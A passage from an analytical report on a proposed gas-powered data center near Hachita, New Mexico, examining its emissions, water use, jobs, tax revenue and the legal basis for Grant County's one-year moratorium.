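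Searchlight New Mexico reported that the annual emissions would match those of about 282,600 cars. The comparison is reasonable, since 1.1 million metric tons works out to 3.9 tons a car, which is what a car emits by burning 440 gallons of gasoline, enough for 11,000 miles at 25 miles to the gallon. Common estimates for an average car are slightly higher, at 4 to 4.6 metric tons, which would put total emissions at 1.1 to 1.3 million tons. The company may have counted other equipment or other greenhouse gases, or someone may have mistaken short tons for metric ones.

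Searchlight New Mexico described 2.3 million cubic feet of gas, the amount the Hachita plant would use in an hour, as enough to power 900 homes for a year. This is almost certainly wrong, because it would leave each home about 2,600 cubic feet a year, and an American home with gas heating uses close to 61,000. The plant would use 55 million cubic feet in a day, which is about 61,000 for each of 900 homes, so someone probably confused the hourly and daily figures. Over a full year, the plant could use as much gas as roughly 330,000 homes.

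The car comparison is good evidence that the company meant 2.3 million cubic feet an hour. It could have meant 2.3 million a day, with the 900 homes being right, but even that daily amount would be far too small for 900 homes, and the annual emissions would match those of only about 12,000 cars.

### Maximum emissions and the solar panels

All of these estimates assume that the plant runs continuously at full output, since a permit notice usually gives the maximum emissions. Actual emissions are normally lower because generators stop for maintenance and some are spares. But a data center's demand for power is steadier than that of most customers, so a plant that supplies one by itself might come fairly close to the maximum.

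The 714 megawatts of solar power that Granite Renewables described in October could greatly reduce emissions. Solar panels in a sunny desert average perhaps 25 to 30 percent of their rated output over day and night, which would be about 180 to 215 megawatts here. If the data center needed a constant 340 megawatts and had enough batteries to use all the solar power, the panels could supply more than half of its electricity, and emissions could fall from 1.1 million metric tons a year to between 400,000 and 500,000.

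But the developer, or whoever buys the site, could use the solar power to run additional warehouses instead. The gas plant would then keep running at full output, and its emissions would stay near 1.1 million tons. The gas plant would also generate more electricity over the year than the panels, even though the solar project has a much larger capacity in megawatts. The company called the gas "supplemental", but that word does not limit how much gas the site could burn, as a binding cap on annual use would.

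The county should also check that the panels would supply the data center. Willis reported that Oracle's planned renewable energy may not directly power Project Jupiter. Renewable energy elsewhere can reduce a company's reported emissions, or even total emissions, but it doesn't reduce the gas burned at the site.

The other pollutants listed in the company's notice are a greater concern than carbon dioxide for people living downwind. Gas-fired generators typically emit nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide, fine particles and unburned organic compounds. Nitrogen oxides help form ozone, which irritates the lungs. The amounts depend heavily on the generators and their pollution controls, so they cannot be calculated from the gas figure alone. The permit application should give the tons of each pollutant and the assumptions behind them, and air modeling would help show how much reached Hachita, Playas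 and other communities.

### The state's climate goals

Drew Goretzka of the Environment Department told Searchlight New Mexico that the greenhouse gas emissions in the notice were "contrary to New Mexico's climate goals", but also said that the department does not currently have the authority to regulate such emissions. The department therefore cannot reject the plant because of its carbon dioxide emissions.

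*New Mexico and El Paso Spent Millions on Climate Plans* (Mendoza-Moyers and Ratje, 2026) reports that New Mexico has put targets for reducing greenhouse gases into state law. In December 2025, state officials published a plan for deep cuts by 2050, but it did not account for data center construction. The Energy Transition Act does little to fill this gap because it excludes power that goes directly to a customer. A large private gas plant can therefore add to the state's emissions without anyone having to make matching cuts elsewhere.

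The Hachita plant's maximum emissions would be about a seventh of those from Project Jupiter. Jupiter's fuel cells could emit more greenhouse gases than Albuquerque and Las Cruces combined, according to KANW's *NM Environment Department schedules October hearing for Project Jupiter air quality permit* (2026). Stacy Tellinghuisen of Western Resource Advocates, a conservation group, told El Semanario (2026) that 2 to 3 million tons a year would be more than the electric utility PNM emits across its system. If so, the Hachita plant running at full output would emit more than a third as much as PNM.

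Supporters of the project could fairly argue that blocking it would do little to reduce global emissions if the same data center went to Texas and burned gas there. On-site solar might even make Hachita the cleaner choice. But New Mexico's targets cover the state's own emissions, so any emissions from Hachita would count against them even if a Texas site would have emitted more. The argument also depends on how much gas the other site would use, which nobody can know before there is another site.

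The 1.1 million ton figure covers only the gas used at the ranch. Wells and pipelines leak some methane, a much stronger greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide, before the gas reaches a generator. Including those leaks would increase the project's total effect by an amount that depends on where the gas comes from.

### Siwik's estimate of 6,500 acre-feet

Allyson Siwik estimated that the data center could use up to 6,500 acre-feet of water from the Hachita Basin. Searchlight New Mexico reported the estimate without giving a time period or explaining how Siwik reached it. Water rights in New Mexico are normally measured in acre-feet a year, so Siwik probably meant annual use. That would be 2.1 billion gallons a year, or 5.8 million gallons a day.

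The data center's annual water use depends heavily on the period that the 6,500 acre-feet covers. If that were the total for 30 years, the data center would use about 217 acre-feet a year. Meta's data center in Los Lunas, south of Albuquerque, uses an average of 213 acre-feet a year, mostly for cooling, according to *Data Centers* (Trujillo, 2025), a presentation from the Office of the State Engineer, which decides on water rights.

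*Thirsty Data*, a presentation to New Mexico legislators, puts the average water use of data centers at about 95 gallons per megawatt-hour, mainly for cooling (Cook and Kinney, 2026). At that rate, a data center that used 240 to 340 megawatts all year would need about 610 to 870 acre-feet. Siwik's annual estimate is at least seven times as high and would fit a data center of about 2,500 megawatts, roughly the size of Project Jupiter.

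Siwik may have expected a much larger campus than the gas plant alone could support, or a cooling system that uses far more water than average. But physics limits how much water cooling can use. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, and evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of it. Removing all the heat from a 340-megawatt data center this way would take about 3,600 acre-feet a year, or perhaps 4,800 including water to replace the salty water the operator must drain from the system. The figure of 6,500 acre-feet therefore seems too high for the gas plant alone, though it would be possible if the solar panels ran additional warehouses.

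Siwik's estimate was "as much as" 6,500 acre-feet, so it is best read as a worst case for a large campus. It is still useful as a warning, because the company had given the public no figure to compare it with, but a commissioner should not use it as a forecast without seeing the calculation.

Even water use at the lower estimates might be a problem, depending on how much usable water the Hachita Basin contains, how quickly it refills, and how much ranchers and others already have the right to pump. Siwik's published estimate included none of this information. Trujillo told legislators that New Mexico had only limited fresh groundwater available for new rights and no unclaimed surface water, and that mapping of the state's aquifers was unfinished.

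Another option would be brackish water, which is groundwater too salty to count as fresh. The state has set aside $40 million to develop more of it. Treating it takes energy and leaves concentrated salt to dispose of. Pumping it can still affect other wells, so the State Engineer's staff would review that too.

### Evaporative and closed-loop cooling

The data center's water use probably depends more on its cooling system than on anything else. In an evaporative system, water absorbs heat from the building and then passes through a cooling tower, where some of it evaporates and carries the heat away. Salts stay behind in the remaining water, so the operator has to drain some of it regularly as "blowdown" and replace both the drained and the evaporated water with fresh water. Evaporation works best in dry air, as El Semanario reported, so the dry climate around Hachita makes this kind of cooling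 attractive even though it also makes water scarce.

A closed-loop system circulates the same liquid through sealed pipes, and fans can blow the heat into the outside air. Cowboy State Daily's *Natrona County Residents Pack Meeting To Hear Plans* (2026) reports that Thornock, a representative of a proposed gas-powered data center, compared such a system to "a car radiator but for computers" at a public meeting in Natrona County, Wyoming. The company would change the liquid every five or six years. Thornock said cooling the 1,250-megawatt site would take as much water each year as 15 homes, which would be less than 4 acre-feet at Trujillo's allowance of a quarter of an acre-foot per household.

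This is the developer's own forecast, but very low water use is plausible if fans remove all the heat. Fans and mechanical chillers use more electricity than evaporative cooling, especially on hot afternoons, so saving water at Hachita could mean burning more gas. A data center described as "closed-loop" may still use a lot of water, because the sealed loop around the computers can pass its heat to a cooling tower that evaporates water outside.

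| Case | Acre-feet a year | Gallons a day |
|---|---|---|
| Closed loop, at the average first promised for all of Project Jupiter | 22 | 20,000 |
| Average data center water use, 240 to 340 megawatts | 610 to 870 | 550,000 to 780,000 |
| All heat removed by evaporation, 340 megawatts, before blowdown | 3,600 | 3.2 million |
| Siwik's estimate, if annual | 6,500 | 5.8 million |

The middle of this range is realistic for a desert site. A very large data center complex proposed in Imperial County, in the California desert, would use about 750,000 gallons a day, according to KPBS's *After months of public pressure, Imperial County passes temporary moratorium* (2026). That is about 840 acre-feet a year.

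### Project Jupiter's changing water figures

Generators can also use a lot of water, as people in Doña Ana County learned from Project Jupiter. *New Mexico Data Center Plan Faces Water Concerns* (Raffetto, 2025) reports that the project's developers originally promised closed-loop cooling. The system would take 10 million gallons for its first fill, then use an average of 20,000 gallons a day and a maximum of 60,000. The average comes to about 22 acre-feet a year.

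In April 2026, Nat Chakeres, the State Engineer's general counsel, said the project's two gas-fired power plants would need nearly a million gallons of water a day. That is about 1,100 acre-feet a year and almost 50 times what the developers had disclosed, according to *Project Jupiter water use claim rankles opponents and supporters* (2026). Residents had learned very little about the whole site's water needs from a promise about cooling the computers.

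The developers then changed the power source. Oracle (2026), the project's tenant, told the state that fuel cells would replace the gas turbines and diesel generators. The data center and fuel cells together would use about 11 million gallons of non-potable water, recycled in closed loops, according to Michigan Public's *Worries over water as a giant data center moves*. This seems to be the amount needed to fill the system, not a yearly total. If so, the site would need about 34 acre-feet initially and smaller amounts afterward, compared with 1,100 acre-feet a year for the turbines.

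Opponents still cite a much larger number. Melanie Stansbury, a member of Congress from New Mexico, used state documents to argue that Jupiter could consume up to 2,400 acre-feet a year, according to Utah Public Radio's *New Mexico's massive data center is facing more criticism over its water* (2026). The sod farm that sold its water rights to the project had rights to the same amount, so this is probably the most the project could legally pump. Oracle's figure is what it expects to need. Stansbury's number still matters because a company that holds the larger right might use more of it if its plans change again.

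Turbines at Hachita would need about 95 acre-feet of water a year if they used it at the same rate as Jupiter's original ones. That is far below Siwik's estimate but more than four times the average use first promised for all of Jupiter. Generating power from gas on site would use this water at the ranch, while a data center on grid power relies on water used at power plants elsewhere.

To settle the water figures, the county would need a water rights application, which would show the source and amount, and engineering plans for the cooling system and generators. The plans might not be final until a buyer takes over the site from Granite Renewables. A binding limit on total water use that included the generators would be more dependable than a promise to use a particular cooling system.

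## Jobs and public revenue

If Grant County refused the Hachita data center, it would probably give up 30 to 100 permanent jobs and many more temporary construction jobs. The data center could bring the county government several million dollars a year in tax revenue, or very little, depending mainly on whether the commissioners granted a tax break.

### What Granite Renewables promised in Colorado and Wyoming

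Searchlight New Mexico's September report on the project gave no figures for jobs, investment or taxes, so the best guide is what the company told the two counties where it was planning similar projects.

Blake Marcus expected 1,000 to 2,000 people to work for about two years on building a data center in Logan County, Colorado, according to the county's minutes. The finished center would permanently employ 50 to 100 people in well-paid and often technical jobs, a number described in the minutes as conservative. Andrew Fritzer of the local economic development corporation put the potential investment at $15 billion, Best reported.

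The company's June 2026 application to Platte County, Wyoming, gives higher figures of about $26 billion in investment and 250 to 300 permanent full-time jobs. The Wyoming project appears to be smaller than the Colorado one, so it is unclear why it would need so many more people. The company may have counted contractors in only one of the two job figures, or it may have become more optimistic. Two months after the application, the project's size was still undecided and more detailed workforce projections were yet to come, according to *Platte County Recommends Rezoning Private Ranchland For Proposed Data Center* (Meadows, 2026). If the company offers Grant County a similar number, the commissioners should ask what size of data center it is based on.

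### How many jobs, and for whom

A data center in Cheyenne, Wyoming, is about as large as the Hachita gas plant could support. It will have up to 302 megawatts of computing capacity and 40 full-time jobs, according to SVI News. With the same number of permanent jobs per megawatt, a data center of 240 to 340 megawatts at Hachita would have 32 to 45 permanent employees. The Cheyenne project's developer, Related Digital, also expects more than 700 construction jobs there.

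Project Jupiter's developers have promised more jobs per megawatt. Early projections included more than 2,500 construction jobs and roughly 750 permanent ones, according to KOTS's *$165 Billion “Project Jupiter” Data Center Proposed Next Door*. Project Jupiter would have 2,450 megawatts of generation, and the same ratio of permanent jobs to megawatts would mean 73 to 104 permanent jobs at Hachita. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reported a similar estimate from a report to Grand County, Utah, which found that large data centers may employ about 30 to 100 full-time workers, mostly in technical and security roles.

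Some rural projects are expected to create more jobs. Supporters of one in Uinta County, Wyoming, expect about 200 permanent jobs after 3,800 in construction, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Uinta County OKs Huge Data Center* (2026). A $17 billion project in Millard County, Utah, would add 106 jobs, according to Clarke's *Creekstone Energy, LLC Commits $17 Billion to Millard County Data Center Project*. Hachita could also exceed 100 jobs if the campus grows or if the generators and solar panels need many additional staff.

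Grant County residents would not necessarily get these jobs. Marcus told Logan County that most of the construction workers would come from outside the area because the work is so specialized. He offered classes at the local junior college to prepare people for the permanent jobs, and Grant County could ask for something similar at Western New Mexico University. But employees might well live in Lordsburg or Deming and do much of their spending in Hidalgo and Luna counties.

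Fifty jobs could still make a difference around Hachita and Playas. In Platte County, supporters of Granite's project talked about young people leaving and a school district losing students. Steve Sherard, a retired attorney, recalled that residents had also feared the Laramie River Station, a power plant built nearby in the late 1970s, but said "some fine people" had come with it. Bill Klein, a planning commissioner, remembered the plant's temporary housing and told the developers that residents were afraid Wheatland would double in size within three years. A thousand construction workers would change Hachita much more than Wheatland.

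### Property tax, gross receipts tax and the bond

A data center would pay a New Mexico county mainly through two taxes. Property tax is due every year on a third of the property's value, and the county shares the money with schools and other public bodies. Gross receipts tax is similar to a sales tax but also covers services, including construction, so a large project produces a lot of it while it is being built and much less afterward.

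An industrial revenue bond can remove most of the property tax on a data center. The county issues the bond, and the company or its lenders usually buy it. The county then holds title to the buildings and equipment and leases them to the company, whose rent repays the bond. Because the county is the legal owner, the property is exempt from property tax, typically for up to 30 years. The company usually agrees to make a smaller payment in lieu of taxes, and it can also avoid gross receipts tax on much of its equipment.

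Local taxpayers do not have to repay the bond if the project fails, so "phantom debt" is a fair description in Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Centers Near Tax Break With $165 Billion of Phantom Debt* (2025). The bond amount mainly sets how much property the tax break can cover.

### What Doña Ana County gave up for Project Jupiter

Doña Ana County approved up to $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds for Project Jupiter (The Big Bend Sentinel, 2025). Its commissioners voted 4–1 for the project in September 2025, according to The Daily Lobo's *Project Jupiter*.

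The developers would pay $12 million a year in lieu of property tax, or $360 million over 30 years, according to *IRBs and GRT Share as an Incentive Tool*, an October 2025 presentation to New Mexico legislators. The 1,200 acres of empty desert had been producing $55,427 a year, so nearly all of the $12 million is a gain by the presentation's accounting.

That is correct if the alternative was no project, but a fully taxed project would have paid far more. The presentation values the land and buildings at $21 billion, of which a third, $7 billion, would be taxable. The tax on the empty land was about $34 for every $1,000 of taxable value. At that rate, the tax on the land and buildings would be about $240 million a year, and 5 percent of that is $12 million. The "95 percent abatement" therefore seems to apply only to the real estate, with no payment for the $144 billion of equipment. The tax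 on the computers would have been very large at first, then shrunk between replacements as they quickly lost value.

The tax break on the real estate alone is worth about $228 million a year, or roughly $300,000 a year for each of the 750 permanent jobs. Doña Ana County probably couldn't have collected all of this money, because the developers might have gone elsewhere. But if they would have come for a smaller tax break, the jobs are expensive.

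The county also agreed to give back some of the gross receipts tax on construction. Under New Mexico's Local Economic Development Act, a project with more than $350 million in construction costs can get back half of the tax that would go to state and local general funds, if every government involved agrees. The presentation estimates that $17 billion of construction would generate $1.1 billion in tax, of which $478 million would be refunded. The state would keep $414 million and the county $212 million. Oracle (2026) cites a state study's estimate of more than $600 million in gross receipts tax.

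Project Jupiter's developers also promised $50 million for water systems. The Daily Lobo describes this as a payment in lieu of property tax, but under the agreement quoted in the presentation, the money comes from "their GRT proceeds", which probably means the company's refund. If so, the county is getting back $50 million of the tax it agreed to give up.

In February 2025 the company expected $5 billion of construction over a decade (New Mexico Economic Development Department, 2025), but the October presentation put the figure at $17 billion. The promised payment also rose, from $300 million in August (Mendoza-Moyers, 2025) to $360 million later. The higher payment suggests that a county can get better terms by bargaining, though the extra $2 million a year is small compared with the tax break.

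### What Grant County might collect

The Hachita developer had not asked for incentives by early September, according to KRWG. If it never does, Grant County could collect the full property tax.

Project Jupiter's land and buildings are worth about $8.6 million for each megawatt of generation. At that rate, a data center of 240 to 340 megawatts might have roughly $2.1 billion to $2.9 billion of real estate. The table applies Santa Teresa's tax rate and assumes that the county government's share of the tax would be about a third, as it was for the empty land there.

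| Annual property tax on the real estate | All public bodies | County government |
|---|---|---|
| Full tax | $24 million to $33 million | $8 million to $11 million |
| After a 95 percent abatement | $1.2 million to $1.7 million | $400,000 to $550,000 |

Grant County's tax rates may differ, and equipment could add a great deal to the full tax, but the estimate is in a plausible range. The Cheyenne data center's developer expects its first phase to bring the city and state more than $250 million over 15 years, or about $17 million a year, under Wyoming's different tax system.

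Construction would also bring the county one-time revenue from gross receipts tax, which might total $27 million to $38 million over the building period at Santa Teresa's rates and with no refund. The commissioners would be unwise to pay for permanent services with this money.

A company could still ask for incentives. Marcus told Logan County that, once construction started, payments in lieu of taxes would give the county "consistent cash flow". A company that expected to pay its full property tax would have little need for such payments. Granite stated in its Wyoming application that the project does not require county subsidies, but the larger company that later takes over a site may want a tax break. The commissioners could refuse the request, because a county bond needs their approval.

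The lack of a request also weakens the county's bargaining position. Doña Ana County used its bond negotiations to get commitments on matters other than tax. Commissioner Manuel Sanchez told The Daily Lobo that the county had required Project Jupiter to comply by 2045 with the state's clean energy law, which would not otherwise have applied. A developer that wants nothing from Grant County has less reason to sign an agreement like that, so the county would have to rely more on its ordinances.

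A one-year pause costs the county much less than a refusal. If the pause only delays a data center by a year, the county collects roughly the same taxes a year later. It would lose a large amount only if the developer left and nobody replaced it.

### Revenue in places that already have data centers

Another Grant County, in Washington State, has had data centers for years. A state workgroup compared that county's ten largest taxpayers in 2006 with its ten largest in 2025, seven of which were data centers. The top ten's combined assessed value rose from $313 million to $6.14 billion, and their taxes rose from $4.25 million to $54.27 million, according to EconoTimes' *Grant County Data Centers Used 37% of Utility Load in 2025* (2026).

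This is good evidence that data centers can greatly enlarge a rural tax base, but weaker evidence of how much they added, because the comparison includes three other taxpayers and does not show what the county would have collected without data centers. The finding should also apply to a remote site with its own power, since property tax depends on the property's value, which generators would increase. But one campus would bring in less than a cluster, and an industrial revenue bond could remove most of the benefit.

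In New Mexico, Meta began building a data center in Los Lunas in 2015. The village's annual gross receipts tax collections rose from $11 million to $40 million over the following decade, according to the legislative presentation. The presentation lists this as a 350 percent increase, but the correct figure is about 264 percent. The population also grew by 20 percent, compared with slightly over 1 percent in the rest of the state. Los Lunas is close to Albuquerque, so some of that growth would probably have happened without Meta. Hachita has no large city nearby and few businesses where new residents could spend money.

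Distance from other businesses also makes company estimates of indirect jobs hard to apply to Grant County. Microsoft (2026) reports 320 direct jobs at its data centers around Cheyenne in 2025, and estimates that each operations job creates 4.4 more in local businesses through 2028. Cheyenne is a state capital with plenty of contractors and restaurants. A data center near Hachita would probably buy many of the same services from Deming, Las Cruces or El Paso, so each operations job should create far fewer other jobs in Grant County.

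### Public costs

The county would also have to spend some of the new revenue on the project. In *Platte County Commissioners Push Back, Then OK Industrial Zoning For Data Center*, Meadows (2026) reports that Ian Jolovich, a Platte County commissioner, worried about wear on local infrastructure and the cost of law enforcement, and told Granite's representatives they were "asking us to pick up the risk". He and the other commissioners then unanimously approved the rezoning, with conditions.

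In Colorado, Marcus offered to pay for road improvements and to post a bond to cover the cost of removing the facility even if its owner went bankrupt. Similar terms at Hachita would protect the county from two of the larger costs. It would be harder to get the company to pay for policing and emergency services, particularly during construction, when a thousand or more workers could be living a long drive from Silver City.

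## What a county moratorium can legally stop

Grant County's moratorium can probably stop anyone from building a data center on the private part of the Hurt ranch for a year. It cannot stop Granite Renewables from seeking the state and federal approvals the project may need, and it may not apply to the ranch's state and federal land.

### Who decides what at Hachita

| Decision | Who makes it | Does the moratorium halt it? |
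|---|---|---|
| Land use on private, unincorporated land | Grant County | Yes |
| Air quality permit | Environment Department | No |
| Water rights | Office of the State Engineer | No |
| Use of state trust land | State Land Office | No |
| Use of federal land | The federal agency that manages it, probably the Bureau of Land Management | No |

The county's moratorium alone prevents construction on private land, because a developer with an air quality permit must still follow the county's land-use rules. But Granite Renewables could spend the year working on the other approvals, which can take a long time. If the company gets an air quality permit and water rights by October 2027, it could be ready to build soon after the moratorium ends, provided the county's new rules allow it.

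### The source of the county's power

A New Mexico county has only the powers the legislature grants it and the powers it needs to carry those out. Section 4-37-1 of the New Mexico Statutes gives counties the same powers as municipalities, with some exceptions, and lets commissioners pass ordinances to protect residents' health, safety, prosperity and convenience. Lawyers call this general authority the police power.

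Counties may also zone land, which means regulating what people can build in each district. Zoning is optional, according to the American Planning Association's *New Mexico Statutes*, which is how Socorro County could have none. A county without districts can still regulate a land use throughout its territory. In *Opinion No. 94-01*, written for the state attorney general's office, Udall and Kulseth (1994) quoted a 1980 New Mexico ruling that a county may treat its whole territory as a single zone. A countywide halt on data centers seems to do that.

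In *Brazos Land, Inc. v. Board of County Comm'rs* (Chavez, 1993), New Mexico's Court of Appeals also upheld Rio Arriba County's moratorium on new subdivisions. A developer had applied in June 1985 to divide its land into 99 lots, and the State Engineer's Office objected to the water plans in July. In October, the county stopped approving subdivisions while it wrote stricter rules on density and groundwater contamination. The commissioners first planned to end the moratorium in March 1986, then extended it to June. They rejected the developer's application under the new rules.

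Chavez, writing for all three judges, held that the moratorium was a valid use of the county's powers. It was limited in time and scope, and the stricter rules reasonably served residents' health and safety. Grant County's similar moratorium lasts a year instead of about eight months, but it covers only one kind of development.

A developer could argue that the two cases differ because state law expressly lets counties regulate subdivisions, including their water and waste, while the general grant of powers does not mention data centers. This argument is reasonable but would probably fail, because Chavez also relied on that general grant. The commissioners would still be wise to put their reasons on record, because a halt that gives the county time to study groundwater and air pollution is easier to defend than one based on dislike of the company.

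### State and federal land

County ordinances apply to private and federal land outside incorporated towns, under the New Mexico Statutes' *Areas in which county ordinances are effective* (2020). The section does not mention state land. Udall and Kulseth concluded that state land is immune from county zoning unless a statute expressly says otherwise, and they found no such statute. Sierra County's moratorium has the same gap, since it would not prevent a data center on state land at Spaceport America, as Sierra County Citizen reported.

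Grant County could easily lose if it argued that a private company leasing state trust land should not share the state's immunity, because the main ruling that Udall and Kulseth cited also denied that a city has any inherent right to control state land. An attorney general's opinion is advice that courts can reject, but a county would take a risk by ignoring it.

The county's power over federal land is also uncertain. The statute makes county ordinances effective there, but the US Constitution makes federal law supreme. Udall and Kulseth reviewed ordinances in which several counties, including neighboring Luna County, had tried to control federal decisions about grazing, wilderness and wildlife, and found that they had no legal effect. A moratorium on private data centers interferes less with federal authority, so it might stand until a federal agency approved a project. The county would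 then probably have to allow that project.

A developer could therefore try to avoid the moratorium by moving its buildings onto the ranch's state or federal land. It would need consent from the government that owns the land, which the state land commissioner refused for the Spaceport America project. The county could still halt any supporting infrastructure on the private part of the ranch.

### Notice, and the weakness of a resolution

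Before a county votes on an ordinary ordinance, a majority of its commissioners must direct that a newspaper publish the title and a summary at least two weeks ahead, according to the law on FindLaw. For a zoning ordinance, the county must publish a notice once a week for two consecutive weeks both before and after the vote, under the New Mexico Statutes' *Adoption of county zoning ordinances* (2019).

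Udall and Kulseth treated ordinances that regulate land use as zoning, whatever the counties called them. A county adopting a moratorium is therefore safest if it follows the stricter rules for zoning ordinances. In 1973 the Court of Appeals ruled that a county's zoning ordinance was invalid because the county had not published it properly. A developer trying to overturn Grant County's moratorium would probably check the notice dates first.

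The notices need only give a general summary, and the county can publish them as legal notices in the newspaper, much as Site Layer 1 did in August. The county does not have to notify each landowner individually about a new, comprehensive zoning ordinance that affects the whole community. A developer might argue that a halt on one kind of building is not comprehensive and that affected landowners should have received individual notice, although the halt applies throughout the unincorporated county.

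The moratorium may also have taken effect after the day of the vote. Under the New Mexico Statutes' *County ordinances; recording and publication; effective date* (2026), an ordinary county ordinance takes effect 30 days after the clerk records it, unless the commissioners declare that public peace, health and safety require it sooner. Without that declaration, an ordinance recorded on October 22 would take effect on November 21. A zoning ordinance cannot take effect until at least 15 days after the last notice. If the county counted the year from a later effective date, it would have a few more weeks in 2027 to finish its rules.

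A resolution would have been quicker, but it probably would not have bound a developer building on private land. Commissioners normally use resolutions to state a position or instruct their staff, and the statutes give them power over private land through ordinances. Udall and Kulseth similarly wrote that a county land-use plan has no legal effect by itself, although a county can adopt one as an ordinance. Grant County's agenda listed an ordinance, so the moratorium should not have this problem.

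Residents who want a permanent ban cannot get one by referendum, because the New Mexico Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that a county cannot zone by popular vote. They would have to persuade a majority of all the commissioners, not just of those at the meeting.

### Vested rights

A vested right protects a developer from rules that a government adopts after a project has reached a certain stage. Under the test in Chavez's ruling, the developer must have received approval from the regulatory body and then substantially changed its position in reliance on that approval, usually by spending a lot of money. The Rio Arriba developer had no vested right because it had only a pending application.

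Site Layer 1 seems to be in an even weaker position. In August it gave notice that it planned to apply for a state permit, and there is no sign that the county had approved anything. The company may have spent a lot on studies over the previous year, but without an approval, it could not have been relying on one when it spent that money.

Even an early approval may not give a developer a vested right to build under the old rules. In *Andalucia Dev. Corp., Inc. v. City of Albuquerque* (Kennedy, 2010), developers wanted to avoid a new city fee. Albuquerque had approved a site plan in 2001 that set tract boundaries, road access and building heights, and the developers had bought land covered by the plan and spent millions of dollars. The court found no vested right because the city had not yet approved the individual lots and could have refused to. Kennedy quoted an earlier ruling that a developer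 may acquire a vested right once it has a building permit and spends a considerable sum in reliance on it.

The protection can be strong after that point. Chavez described another New Mexico case in which a county approved a subdivision and then adopted new rules. The court refused to apply them to the project because the owner had taken on extensive obligations in reliance on the approval.

The outcome is less certain if Granite Renewables gets its air quality permit during the moratorium and then orders generators. The company could argue that a regulatory body had approved its project. This argument looks weak, since the permit would establish only that the emissions met state air quality rules, not that the land could be used for a data center. But Chavez and Kennedy involved approvals from the same local government that had changed its rules, so they don't directly address a state permit.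 Grant County could reduce its legal risk by telling the company in writing that any money it spends before the new rules are ready is at its own risk.

These rulings slightly weaken the case for halting data centers before studying them, because Granite Renewables could not have escaped new rules just by preparing an application. The more serious danger was that a developer would get a building permit, or finish part of a data center, before the county had any rules to apply.

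### Whether the county might owe compensation

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. A regulation can count as a taking if it restricts the owner severely enough. *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (Stevens, 2002) is the US Supreme Court's main ruling on when a moratorium counts as a taking.

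The Tahoe agency had adopted two moratoriums that together stopped nearly all building on some environmentally sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months. Runoff from development was harming the lake's clear water, and the agency needed time to write a regional plan. About 400 of the plaintiffs owned vacant lots, most of them bought to build a home on later. The plaintiffs argued that a government owes compensation whenever it denies an owner all economic use of land, even temporarily.

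The court rejected this argument 6–3. Stevens reasoned that courts must consider the property as a whole, including its future use, and that land recovers its value when a temporary ban ends. An automatic rule would also require payment for many ordinary permit delays. Officials might then rush their planning or stop using moratoriums, and landowners would have a reason to build quickly before new rules took effect.

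A moratorium can still be a taking in a particular case. Courts weigh its economic effect, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing and the character of the government's action. They also consider how long the moratorium lasts, and Stevens accepted that one of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism".

Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, argued that the owners had lost the use of their land for almost six years, counting the time a court order blocked building after the moratoriums ended. He thought this was much the same for an owner as the government taking over a lease, which it would have to pay for. But he distinguished the Tahoe ban from typical moratoriums, which are shorter and stop only certain kinds of development, such as fast-food restaurants.

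Grant County's moratorium is much closer to the typical kind. The Hurts can keep ranching, so they would probably struggle to win compensation even under Rehnquist's approach. Granite Renewables would have trouble showing that it reasonably expected to build without any new local rules. Stevens also cited a federal ruling that a 30-month halt on development within Petroglyph National Monument, in Albuquerque, was not a taking.

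The county's risk would grow if it kept extending the moratorium without making progress on its rules. Stevens left fixed limits to state legislatures. His list of states that had already set them included Colorado, with a limit of six months, but not New Mexico.

### The microgrid law

The Energy Transition Act's clean-energy rules don't cover on-site gas generation, which makes the county's decision more important. In 2025, legislators also made it easier to build microgrids, local electric systems that can run independently of the main grid.

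The New Mexico Legislature's *HB 93* (2025) was mainly about utilities modernizing the grid. A Senate floor amendment on March 20 added permission to generate and distribute "self-sourced power". *How a law to allow microgrids made way* (Guzmán, 2026) describes the amendment as a reduced version of a failed bill by state senator Michael Padilla.

Padilla had argued that microgrids would help underserved communities, use clean energy and reduce greenhouse gases. Jennifer Bradfute, a lobbyist for one of Project Jupiter's developers, sat beside Padilla at a committee meeting and said the company was focusing on solar power. Kristina Ortez, a state representative and co-author of the main bill, believed the amendment would benefit hospitals, schools and fire departments. She felt "hoodwinked" when she realized months later that it had made way for Project Jupiter. Critics called the amendment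 an "end run around public regulation".

Microgrids have benefits that don't depend on exempting large gas plants from clean-energy rules. Guzmán noted that hospitals, universities and tribes use them for more reliable power, often from solar or wind. A data center with its own power plant may also spare other customers the cost of expanding the grid. Bradfute emphasized solar power, but Project Jupiter's developers later planned to run the project on gas.

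Legislators returned to the subject in 2026 with the proposed Microgrid Oversight Act. Advanced Energy United's *New Mexico's Compressed 30-Day Session* explains that the industry group did not support the bill as drafted but thought large users that supply their own power needed some guardrails. A microgrid bill in the New Mexico Legislature that year defined a microgrid as able to generate at least 20 megawatts. The Hachita gas plant would probably generate at least 12 times that amount.

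A developer might argue that the microgrid law overrides the county's halt on generators, since a county ordinance cannot conflict with state law. The argument seems weak because permission to generate power does not include permission to build a power plant anywhere. A future state law on data centers could override the county much more clearly. Udall and Kulseth cited a New Mexico case in which a state law displaced a local ordinance already in force, so the legislature could change what Grant County may halt before the year is over.

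### Texas and Utah

Texas counties take a much larger legal risk when they adopt a moratorium. Counties in both Texas and New Mexico have only the powers their legislatures grant them, but Texas has generally not let its counties zone land or block development. Hill County's narrowly approved one-year pause was apparently the first by a Texas county, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The order also covered battery storage and power generation projects but exempted existing projects, Lakelander reported. A data center developer soon sued the county and three commissioners for $100 million.

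Developers had proposed eight data centers in Hood County, Texas, where the commissioners twice voted down a moratorium, 3–2 each time. On the day of the first vote, state senator Paul Bettencourt asked the Texas attorney general to investigate any county that tried to adopt one. He said counties had no constitutional authority to do so and would create "a crazy patchwork quilt" of rules. In New Mexico, the objection to a patchwork of rules would be an argument for a statewide law, but it would not show that counties lack the power to act.

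Hood County was sued even though it rejected the moratorium. The commissioners approved one data center's concept plan, then revoked it after a local water utility refused to supply the project. The developer sued, and the county faced another lawsuit after delaying votes on two other projects, The Texas Tribune reported. This supports Grant County's decision to pause early, because a developer that loses its approval has a better claim than one that never had it. New Mexico's vested rights rulings also support this distinction.

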